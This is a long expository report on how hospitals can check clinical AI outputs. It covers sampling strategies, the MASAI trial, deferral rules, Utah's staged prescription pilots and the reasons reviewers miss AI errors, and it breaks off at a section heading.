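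A hospital can sample the unflagged cases, but a random sample must be large to find rare misses. If clinicians checked 300 of the 8,920 cases, they would have about a 29% chance of finding at least one of the 10 missed patients. A 95% chance would require checking about 2,300 cases, which at 4 minutes each would take 153 hours, more than twice the 72 hours they spend on a first look at the flags. Sampling mostly from cases that scored just below the alert threshold is more efficient, because misses are probably most common there. The hospital can rely on later diagnoses to find other misses.

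Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mobile AI-Assisted Oral Lesion Triage for Community Oral Cancer Screening*, had specialists check every usable image so they could count what a review of only the flagged images would have missed. Between June and December 2025, trained non-specialist staff photographed the mouths of 602 people at community screening events in eastern Taiwan. An AI system marked lesions red (refer to a specialist), yellow (follow up) or green (no evident risk of cancer). Three oral and maxillofacial specialists then examined all 4,283 usable images, including those with no mark.

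The AI raised 68 red flags, and the specialists confirmed 12 of them as high risk. The specialists also found four high-risk lesions that the AI had not marked red. It had marked one yellow and one green, and had not detected the other two. The table shows what wider checking would have found.

| What the specialists check | Findings to check | High-risk lesions found (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Red flags only | 68 | 12 |
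| Red and yellow | 413 | 13 |
| Red, yellow and green | 647 | 14 |
| Every image | all 4,283 images | 16 |

Reviewing only the red flags would have greatly reduced the work but missed four dangerous lesions, a quarter of the total. The misses were not random. They included a mixed red and white lesion and one near the edge of the photograph, and Liu and colleagues also point to low contrast and lesions only partly in view. A programme with few specialists could direct its extra checks at images like these.

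The 75% sensitivity is uncertain because it is based on only 16 high-risk lesions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 51% to 90%. The true sensitivity may also be lower, because the specialists could see the AI's marks while they searched and may have been less likely to notice a lesion it had not marked. They judged by eye and did not have biopsies for every lesion.

Another 533 images, 11% of those taken, were still unusable after up to three attempts, and the specialists did not assess them. If staff check only flagged cases, they can easily treat an unreadable one as negative because it has no flag. The hospital should therefore count unreadable cases separately and decide who looks at them.

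### Varying the number of readers with the risk score

In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether an AI risk score could be used to decide which mammograms need the second radiologist. This approach can save reading time while a person still looks at every case. It differs from using AI as one of the two readers and sending disagreements to arbitration.

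Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading, and later excluded 19 from the analysis. In the first group, the AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

The main risk is that the single reader misses a cancer that a second reader would have caught. Such a cancer may appear as an interval cancer, one diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening did not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20%. Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026 as *Interval cancer,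 sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The counts of interval cancers come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, and the group sizes from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
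| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Large interval cancers (stage T2 or above) | 38 | 48 |
| Interval cancers of more aggressive subtypes | 43 | 59 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial met its target because the upper end of the confidence interval was below 1.20. The confidence interval also included 1, so the trial does not establish that AI reduced interval cancers. The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant.

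Most of the gain in sensitivity came from finding more cancers at screening, 29% more according to Lund University. The sensitivity figures imply about 338 screen-detected cancers with AI and 262 without, or 76 more cancers found for 11 fewer interval cancers. Radiologists would probably have found many of the rest of these additional cancers at the next screening round, and some may have been growing too slowly ever to cause harm. The trial's two-year follow-up cannot separate these groups. Reassuringly, sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and are more often harmless.

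With AI-supported mammography, radiologists made 44% fewer readings, or a little over one per woman instead of two. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) attributes this figure to an interim analysis published in 2023. The figure is for readings, not hours, so the time saved would be less than 44% if radiologists take longer over each image when reading alone.

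MASAI is the best evidence for reducing human review without harming patients, but it doesn't show that AI can clear mammograms alone, since every mammogram still had a human reader. It also doesn't separate the effect of the risk scores from that of the marks on the image, which could have helped radiologists find more cancers regardless of who read each mammogram. Its results come from one country and one version of one product, Transpara 1.7.0 (named in Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*). In AJMC's *Change is Coming*, Jessie Gommers, the lead author, says only that the results potentially justify using AI to ease the pressure on radiologists.

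A screening programme that copies the arrangement should count interval cancers separately for women whose mammograms had one reader. That takes up to two years, so the programme can get an earlier warning by having a second radiologist read a random sample of the single-read mammograms without seeing the first opinion. It should also track the share of mammograms that score 10. A sudden fall after a new scanner or software update would mean fewer women were getting a second reader, even if their risk had not changed.

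### Letting the AI decide some cases

Under deferral, the AI decides some cases with no human reader at all. The question is how to choose them. A hospital can do it in four steps:

1. Collect past cases with three pieces of information: the AI's score, the clinician's decision and the answer from the reference standard.
2. Group the cases by score and work out how often the AI and the clinician were wrong in each group, giving more weight to a missed disease than to a false alarm.
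3. Pass a group to clinicians if they made fewer weighted errors than the AI, and let the AI decide the others.
4. Test the rule on cases that played no part in setting it.

CoDoC, a method from Google researchers, made this approach well known in medicine. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues published it in 2023 in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians*. CoDoC learns from past cases for which AI scores clinicians are more reliable than the AI. It does not need the images, so a hospital could in principle add it to an AI product it had bought.

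On past data from UK breast screening, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading with arbitration, with the same rate of missed cancers and 66% less work for clinicians. The study calculated these results from stored decisions. No clinician worked alongside the system, so the results can't show how clinicians behave when they no longer review the easy cases.

CoDoC's basic rule compares the accuracy of the AI and the clinician but doesn't account for whether enough clinicians are available. In a hypothetical example, a department handles 10,000 cases a month and counts one missed disease as equal to ten false alarms.

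| AI score | Cases a month | Weighted errors per 1,000 cases if the AI decides | Weighted errors per 1,000 cases if a clinician decides | Errors avoided per 1,000 cases passed to a clinician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 7,000 | 4 | 6 | −2 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 1,500 | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 1,000 | 150 | 60 | 90 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 400 | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 100 | 10 | 30 | −20 |

The department would have 279 weighted errors a month if the AI decided every case and 169 if clinicians did. With deferral, clinicians decide the 2,900 cases that score between 0.1 and 0.9, the AI decides the rest, and the total falls to 153.

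If clinicians have time for only 1,400 cases, they should take those where their judgement avoids the most errors, which score between 0.3 and 0.9. The total rises to 177 weighted errors, slightly more than if clinicians decided every case, but they do only 14% of the reading. The threshold for sending a case to a clinician is therefore the minimum number of errors that a review must avoid. It is zero when clinicians have plenty of time and rises as their time runs short. With more staff, the department could also review the 1,500 cases that score between 0.1 and 0.3. This would take 100 hours a month at 4 minutes each and avoid 24 weighted errors, equivalent to two or three missed diseases.

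Newer methods build these limits in. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, estimate how likely each expert is to be wrong on each case, then assign cases to minimize the expected cost of errors without exceeding anyone's capacity. In tests with simulated teams of nine fraud analysts, the method cut the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% compared with simpler ways of sharing the work. The results may not hold for radiologists, who do different work and, unlike the simulated analysts, get tired. Still, the method addresses the problem that the Becker's panel described, because it starts from the number of people available.

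Under deferral, clinicians don't see the cases where the AI is confidently wrong. Cases with similar scores can have a low average error rate and still include patients for whom the AI does badly, such as those whose scans come from a machine that was rare in the past cases. The clinicians' error rates can also change, because the department estimated them on an ordinary mix of cases and clinicians now see mostly difficult ones. To catch both problems, clinicians can read a random sample of the cases that the AI decided, without seeing its answer, and the department can recalculate the table every few months.

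In the Doctronic pilot, the AI passes requests to a physician based on clinical rules as well as its confidence, for instance when the patient needs new laboratory tests. It passed on 28% of requests in the first five months. Physicians reviewed every request during that time, so they could find errors both in the cases the AI passed on and in those it didn't. Based on the reported percentages, about 9% of all requests went to a physician unnecessarily, and in about 6% the AI recommended a renewal but the physician wanted more information first.

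Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests. The state had already been more cautious in its data sheet on the five-month results. TechTarget quotes the state as welcoming overcaution in a new system and saying of any reduction, "we aren't rushing to see that happen". The state is right to be careful, because if the company changes which requests the system approves, the earlier review no longer describes the system, and physicians would have to check the newly approved kinds of case again.

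### Starting with full review and moving to sampling

Staged withdrawal starts with a person checking every AI output, then uses the results as evidence for lighter checking. It suits new systems because the hospital doesn't have to decide at the start how far to trust them. Utah has written this approach into several agreements with companies, and the agreements' terms differ in important ways.

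The Doctronic agreement, which the Utah Office of AI Policy signed in October 2025, requires physicians to review every renewal for the first 250 patients before the prescription goes out. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every renewal after the prescription goes out. Physicians then review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Each quarter, they also analyse the cases that the AI escalated.

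The state later changed the terms. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the AI must now complete 250 prescriptions in each group of medications before that group moves to review after the event, and the office must approve the move. The change was sensible because the list of approved drugs had 191 entries, so 250 patients would have provided an average of little more than one case per drug. The list includes both vitamin D and the blood thinner apixaban, and a perfect record on one is little evidence of how the AI will do on the other. The state also removed butalbital and flecainide from the list.

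Two later pilots have numerical pass marks. Legion Health's AI renews psychiatric medication under terms from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Nolla Health's AI issues first-time prescriptions for acne treatments. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes Nolla's pass marks, and HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) gives the number of patients at each stage.

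| Pilot | Review before the prescription goes out | Review of every case afterwards | Later sampling | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | 250 patients, later changed to 250 prescriptions per medication group | Next 1,000 patients | 5% to 10% a month | No figure in the signed agreement |
| Legion Health | 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Random monthly sample | Over 98% agreement, then over 99% |
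| Nolla Health | 100 patients, with two physicians per case | Next 400 patients, weekly | At least 10% a month | At least 95% agreement and no missed "hard stops" |

A hard stop is a rule that requires the AI to hand the patient to a physician, for example because the patient is pregnant.

A pass mark based on agreement has two weaknesses. A reviewer who approves everything without looking produces 100% agreement, so careless review helps the AI pass. Physicians also disagree with each other. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with Doctronic's AI as often as they agreed with one another. They agreed with its recommended renewals 91% of the time on first review, so Legion's mark of 98% might fail a competent physician who handled Doctronic's mix of cases. Before setting a pass mark, a hospital should measure how often two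 of its clinicians agree on the same cases. Nolla's rule on hard stops is easier to defend, because an auditor can check whether a pregnant patient received the drug.

The number of cases also limits how low an error rate full review can establish. If physicians find no serious errors in 250 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, or one in 83. If they find none in 1,250 cases, the upper limit falls to about 0.24%, or one in 417. That limit may be low enough for acne cream, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, according to Nolla's chief executive, but it is less reassuring for a blood thinner.

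The early safety results from Doctronic are encouraging but limited. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of AI Policy had received no reports of serious incidents. Doctronic analysed the cases where its AI and the physicians disagreed, and rated the risk to patients from none to "minor-to-moderate". An outside team that tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, which the office judged unlikely to harm ordinary users. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, because most measurements of benefits come in later stages.

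Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) objected in March that there was little evidence of performance before launch and no plan for an independent evaluation. The state has since started one. TechTarget also reports that Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, warned about "scope creep", in which a company significantly changes an accepted tool without the scrutiny it received at the start.

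Once reviewers check only a sample, they will not see most errors, so the arrangement depends on other people noticing them. Doctronic's agreement requires the company to tell pharmacists when a renewal comes from an AI system, and pharmacists can send it to a physician. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. The company must track how often each happens. Pharmacists and patients should catch a wrong dose or an obvious drug interaction, but they are less likely to catch a drug that is slowly damaging a patient's kidneys, because the prescription looks normal and the patient may feel well. That harm would show in blood tests, so somebody has to compare the AI's renewals with patients' later results.

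Checking a small sample is a slow way to find out that a system has become worse. With a 10% check on 1,000 prescription renewals a month, a doubling of the error rate from 1% to 2% would add only about one error to the sample, which reviewers could not distinguish from chance in a single month. It helps to check every complaint, every new drug and every case after a software update, and to sample the rest at random.

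A hospital also needs a rule for returning to full physician review. In Utah's pilots of AI that diagnoses and treats, a critical system failure, data breach or severe adverse event must be reported to regulators within 24 hours. Any of these events also stops the AI from acting alone and returns the whole pilot to full physician review. That rule only works if physicians are available to review, so a hospital that plans to save their time has to know where it would find them at short notice.

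## Why reviewers miss AI errors

Choosing which outputs to check can put an error in front of a person, but that person may still accept it. In a 2025 study, Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients and had physicians review the messages. According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), the physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors, and they caught missing information about as rarely as plain mistakes.

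Reviewers miss errors for several reasons, which need different remedies. For each reason, the table gives a sign that a hospital could look for in its own logs or tests.

| Cause | What the reviewer does | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Follows the AI's answer too readily | Right answers turn wrong after the reviewer sees the AI's answer |
| Persuasive citations and explanations | Takes a relevant-looking source as proof | Wrong outputs get through more often when a source comes with them |
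| Rare errors | Expects the output to be right and stops looking early | Reviewers catch a smaller share of planted errors when real ones are rare |
| Time pressure | Leans on the AI's answer to save effort | Decisions move closer to the AI's when the queue is long |
| Loss of skill | Can no longer do the task well enough to judge it | Scores on unaided cases fall after months of AI use |

### Following wrong advice

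The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found the largest effects of automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, so experience reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

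A test with a real AI model found a smaller effect. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology staff to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first unaided and then, at least two weeks later, with the AI's estimate on screen. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for a common type of genetic test. In 38 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates (7%), someone who had been correct unaided was wrong with the AI. In another 29, the AI's advice corrected an unaided error.

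The 7% is a share of all estimates, including those where the AI was right, so it understates how often staff gave up a correct answer when the AI was wrong. On average, the AI brought estimates closer to the truth, but more people crossed the 25% threshold in the wrong direction than in the right one. A hospital that measured only average accuracy would not have noticed this.

Clinicians' own accounts are a poor guide to how they respond to AI errors. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, only 2 of 65 radiologists said they trusted the AI when it conflicted with their first impression. But in *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, readers followed the AI in 70% of the cases where it missed an abnormality and 76% of those where it reported one that was not there. The tools and tasks differ,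 so the radiologists in the survey may have been describing themselves accurately, but a hospital still has to observe what its own reviewers do.

### The Qazi trial and the dispute over what it shows

Training is one possible solution. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues studied 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They randomly assigned the physicians to two groups of 22 and gave everyone 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Both groups could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as well as their usual references. One group received the original recommendations, while the other received a version in which the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six.

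Physicians could choose whether to use the recommendations, and about 70% in each group did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Three physicians who did not know which group each answer came from then scored the answers on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The group with sound advice averaged 84.9%, and the group with some flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points. The group with some flawed advice named the right leading diagnosis in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group.

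The effect is probably larger than those averages show, because three of the flawed group's six cases came with sound advice. If the physicians did as well on those cases as the other group did, the drop on the remaining three was about 28 points.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that this is the ordinary effect of bad information, not a special bias. A physician would also do worse after a wrong laboratory result or a colleague's bad advice. The trial can't settle this because it compared good AI advice with bad AI advice. No group worked without AI, and none got the same errors from another source.

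Telling the two explanations apart would require an experiment with four groups of physicians: one with no advice, one with correct AI advice, one with wrong AI advice, and one with the same wrong advice credited to a colleague. The experiment would also need to record how often the physicians looked anything up. If they followed the AI's errors more often than the colleague's, or checked them less, that would be automation bias. If they treated both the same way, Zwaan and colleagues would be right.

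Nobody seems to have run this full comparison with physicians, but parts of it exist:

- *Wrong advice against none.* *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice pushed accuracy well below what they achieved without it. This shows harm, but bad advice from a person might do the same.
- *AI against human advice.* van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, showed lay people X-rays with advice labelled as coming from an AI or from other participants. About a third of the advice was wrong. People agreed with wrong advice 26% of the time, and the label made no clear difference. They took about 90 milliseconds longer over the AI's advice, which suggests slightly more caution and not less. A second experiment, which credited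 the human advice to expert radiologists, gave the same main results.
- *How far people move towards advice.* Rosbach and colleagues scored this from 0 (ignored the AI) to 1 (adopted its figure). Someone who first said 20%, saw the AI say 40% and settled on 30% would score 0.5. The staff averaged 0.51, whereas people in other research typically move about 30% of the way towards advice. This points towards a special pull from AI, but it compares different tasks and different people.

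The evidence leans towards Zwaan and colleagues, though the best test of the label used lay people. The answer affects which remedy a hospital should choose. If physicians follow bad AI advice much as they follow any bad advice, teaching them to distrust AI will lead them to reject some good advice too, and having the full record to check against would help them more. Qazi and colleagues had no untrained group, so their trial can't show whether the course helped, but it does show that 20 hours of training was not enough.

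### Citations and explanations

Many newer clinical tools show the sources behind an answer so that the physician can check it. In August 2026, Chanda, Wies and colleagues reported a test of this with 46 physicians working in dermatology (*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*). Their system, CORA, searches guidelines and textbooks and answers with links to the passages it used.

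Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each one, they saw CORA's answer with its passages, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and could then change their own. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

Chanda and colleagues used two measures to separate good reliance from bad. *Relative AI reliance* is how often physicians switched to the AI's answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often they kept their answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong. Ideally both would be 100%. In this report's terms, low relative AI reliance means wrong overrides, and low relative self-reliance means missed errors.

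| | Physician judged that at least one passage supported the AI's answer | Physician judged that none did |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Relative self-reliance | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When a passage seemed to support the AI, physicians took the AI's good advice more than twice as often, but they abandoned their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. A passage can discuss the right disease and drug without showing that the answer is correct. Chanda and colleagues think this kind of citation may be more dangerous than none, because it makes a wrong answer look checkable.

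The second row of the table is based on only 48 decisions. The physicians also rated the citations after seeing the answer, so those it had already persuaded may have rated its sources more generously. To show that citations cause the deference, researchers would have to assign good, irrelevant and missing citations at random.

Trusting a supportive citation was also generally sensible. CORA was right on 92.9% of questions where most raters found a supporting passage and on 65.8% of the others. In this study, physicians gained far more from following supported advice (93 corrections) than they lost (15).

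The counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), more often than the physicians were with its help. Compared with accepting all of CORA's answers, the physicians' judgement corrected 31 errors and introduced 67. They left the other 61 of CORA's 92 errors in place. In 44 of those 61, their own first answer was also wrong, so they missed most of these errors because they didn't know the answer, and only 17 because they gave up a correct one. Exam-style questions favour an AI because they include all the information it needs, whereas a bedside reviewer may know things the AI does not. Even so, a hospital that treats every missed error as automation bias will overlook the errors reviewers miss because they don't know the answer.

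Explanations have a similarly mixed record. In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 13 studies of whether explaining the AI's reasoning improved clinicians' performance. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. In three studies, they made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. The confident, fluent prose of language models may also make people more trusting, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had tested this directly.

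Chanda and colleagues propose that tools warn the user when the search found little, distinguish a source that proves the answer from one that only covers the topic, and require an explicit check before a physician changes an answer. Nobody has yet tested these proposals in their study's setting.

### Feedback that does not correct trust

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians learn from experience that an AI is unreliable. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. The AI labelled half of them "highly sensitive" to a new drug and half "lowly sensitive", but the labels were always uninformative. The physician chose whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

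| | Effective drug (105 physicians) | Useless drug (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug, under either label | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug, under either label | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Lowly sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness for "highly sensitive" patients (0 to 100) | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness for "lowly sensitive" patients (0 to 100) | 51 | 47.2 |
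| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

The physicians' choices helped hide the error. With the effective drug, they would have seen about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients recover and only 14 of the 30 others, because they had treated fewer of the others. With the useless drug, they treated about 23 of the "highly sensitive" patients and saw 16 recover. This looks like success unless one notices that the untreated patients recovered just as often. Physicians could have found the mistake by comparing treated and untreated patients under each label, but most did not.

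The task was artificial because the physicians had no histories or test results. Nobody told them whether the AI had been validated, so they may have assumed it had. An earlier study by the same researchers found the same pattern among ordinary internet users without describing the labels as AI-based, which also slightly supports Zwaan and colleagues.

In Digital Health Insights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026), Vinas recommends training in critical thinking, which has reduced this kind of illusion in other research. Hospitals can also compare the outcomes of patients flagged by an AI with those of similar patients who were not flagged, because a nurse on shift will rarely see both. If a sepsis alert leads to early antibiotics, for example, nurses will see many flagged patients recover, whether or not the alert picked the right ones.

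### When errors are rare

Better AI makes fewer mistakes, which is good for patients but makes the reviewer's job harder, because people tend to overlook things they seldom find. The physicians in the dermatology study used CORA with Llama-4 Scout, a model that a clinic can run on its own computers, but with GPT-5 the system answered 93.0% of the benchmark questions correctly.

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did. When targets are rare, people need more evidence before they report one, and they stop searching sooner.

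The effect also appears in real clinics. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months, slowly enough to keep cancers at about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in one sitting, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, all six found the same seven, and at least one found each of the other eight.

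Evans and colleagues had to compare a clinic with a laboratory, so something besides rarity may have contributed to the missed cancers. Lower motivation is an unlikely explanation, since the radiologists missed more cancers when they believed the patients were real.

Applying these studies of rare diseases to rare AI errors is a reasonable inference. Suppose reviewers miss AI errors at the laboratory rates. An AI that is wrong in 10% of 1,000 outputs makes 100 errors, and reviewers miss 16. An AI that is wrong in 1% makes 10 errors, and reviewers miss 3. Patients are still safer with the more accurate AI, but reviewers have to read about 143 outputs for each error they catch, instead of 12.

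Adding reviewers may not help. In Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, students looked for cancerous blood cells. When one image in ten showed such a cell, they missed 51.1% on average, and a majority vote of seven did worse than a single student. If each of three people is right with probability *p*, and they judge independently, the majority is right with probability

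> *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

If three reviewers each independently miss 30% of errors, a majority vote misses about 22%. But if each misses more than half, the majority misses more errors than a single reviewer would. If one objection were enough to trigger a closer look, extra reviewers would help in both cases, though they would also raise more false alarms.

Epping and colleagues had more success changing what people got used to. On a platform where people label medical images, they kept cancerous cells at 20% of the real work, but set the share among images that came with feedback at either 20% or 50%. People whose feedback images were 50% cancerous missed fewer cancers in the real work. A hospital could do something similar by planting known AI errors among the outputs and telling reviewers afterwards whether they had caught them. Evans and colleagues showed that this is feasible in a working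 clinic, using fictitious patient names and keeping the planted cases out of official reports. They suggested making it a routine form of audit.

The wording of an AI's messages, and which images carry them, can also affect how many errors reviewers miss. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, had students search mammograms, 10% of which showed cancer, with an AI that was wrong about a third of the time. The students relied too much on the AI in every version. They missed fewer cancers when a definite message ("cancer present") appeared only on suspicious images than when the message was vaguer or every image had a verdict. Reassuring messages on cleared scans may therefore do harm, although trained radiologists might respond differently.

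Errors are usually far more common in experiments on reviewers than in practice. For example, the advice was wrong in half of the flawed group's cases in the Qazi trial and in 30% of the later cases in Dratsch's study. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* warns that an unusually high share of cancers can make readers more vigilant. Reviewers may therefore catch a smaller share of errors in practice than they do in studies.

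### Time pressure and case volume

Rosbach and colleagues ran one of the few direct tests of time pressure on people working with clinical AI. Pathology staff judged half of the images with a ten-second countdown. They wrongly switched towards the AI equally often with and without the countdown, at 19 of 280 in each condition. But after a wrong switch, their estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown, compared with 19.4 without it. The score for reliance on the AI also rose under time pressure, from 0.48 to 0.54.

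There were so few wrong switches that the experiment could easily have missed a real increase in their number. The countdown raised the average error from 13.6 to 15.3 points without AI, but with AI the rise was only from 11.7 to 12.2, which was not a clear difference. Hurried staff seem to do better with the AI on average, but worse when it misleads them.

Time limits can make clinicians much less accurate even when there is no AI to check. In *The PERFORM Study*, the accuracy of residents in obstetrics and gynaecology on written scenarios fell from 73.2% to 49.6% under time constraints. A reviewer whose own judgement suffers that much is less able to recognise a wrong AI output.

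Rosbach and colleagues point out, however, that a countdown is not the same as a long queue. A reviewer with 200 outputs to clear can choose where to spend the time, and tires as the day goes on. The figures on volume come from radiologists working without AI. *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* cites an estimate that doubling reading speed raises the risk of overlooking something by 25%. It also cites findings that errors increase beyond 20 body CT scans a day, and that interruptions come every 4 to 12 minutes. In its own survey of 35 radiologists in southern France, 80% read more than 20 CT scans in a four-hour shift.

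There is little evidence on how workload affects the review of AI output. Jackson and colleagues reviewed 45 studies of what makes AI assistance work in medicine, and only two took place in real clinics. Workload was not among the commonly studied factors, which were expertise, explanations, whether the advice was correct and clinicians' attitudes to AI. The review left out studies with fewer than 30 participants, so it may have missed some small experiments.

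Hospitals often buy AI to handle more cases with the same staff, but a reviewer who does well at 20 outputs an hour may not do as well at 60. To test this directly, researchers could plant the same known errors in queues of different lengths and compare how many the reviewers catch. Until someone publishes such a test, a hospital can approximate it by planting its own errors and comparing how many reviewers catch at different hours of the shift and with different numbers of cases waiting.

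### Losing the skill to check

The best-known evidence that clinicians lose skill when they rely on AI comes from colonoscopy. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had started using AI to point out polyps. They compared examinations that doctors did without AI in the three months before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones.

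That is a large drop in a short time, but the study was observational and cannot prove that AI caused it. The centres also did many more colonoscopies in total after the AI arrived, so tired or hurried doctors could account for part of the drop. The patients may have differed too. The study also measured how well doctors worked without AI, which is related to how well they catch its mistakes but not the same.

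Other findings suggest that reviewers who lose skill would miss more AI errors. Very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as inexperienced ones. In the pathology experiment, people with more years in the field relied less on the AI, but those who felt more confident while using it relied on it more. Confidence also rose when the AI was present, so a reviewer who feels sure may just be agreeing with it. Doctors who train with AI from the start could be more likely to miss its errors than those who learned without it, because they may never gain the experience that offers some protection.

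Diaz (2026), in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma*, reports that hospitals are adding safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement. One simple safeguard is to have clinicians handle a fixed share of cases without AI and score their decisions against a reference standard. This keeps them in practice and reveals any decline. In a department with 10,000 cases a month, doing this for 5% of cases at 4 minutes each would take about 33 hours a month, which the workload estimate has to include.

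## Who gives the first opinion, the clinician or the AI

Reviewers can find it hard to set aside an AI answer they have already seen, and a hospital can address this by changing the order of work. In an AI-first design, the clinician judges the case with the AI's answer on screen. In a clinician-first design, the clinician commits to an answer before seeing the AI's, and may then revise it. In a separate-answers design, the clinician and the AI work independently, and the software shows where their answers differ once both have finished.

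The main risk is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Both people and language models do this. Requiring the clinician to commit to an opinion first is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think a problem through before they can accept advice.

| Design | Clinician's time | Bias it invites |
|---|---|---|
| AI first | Shortest, because the clinician starts from a finished answer | The clinician anchors on the AI's answer |
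| Clinician first | A full unaided assessment, then a second look | The clinician gives way to the AI, or the AI copies the clinician if it can see the clinician's answer |
| Separate answers | A full unaided assessment, then time on each difference | Little until someone has to settle a difference, when either side's authority may decide it |

### A trial of both orders

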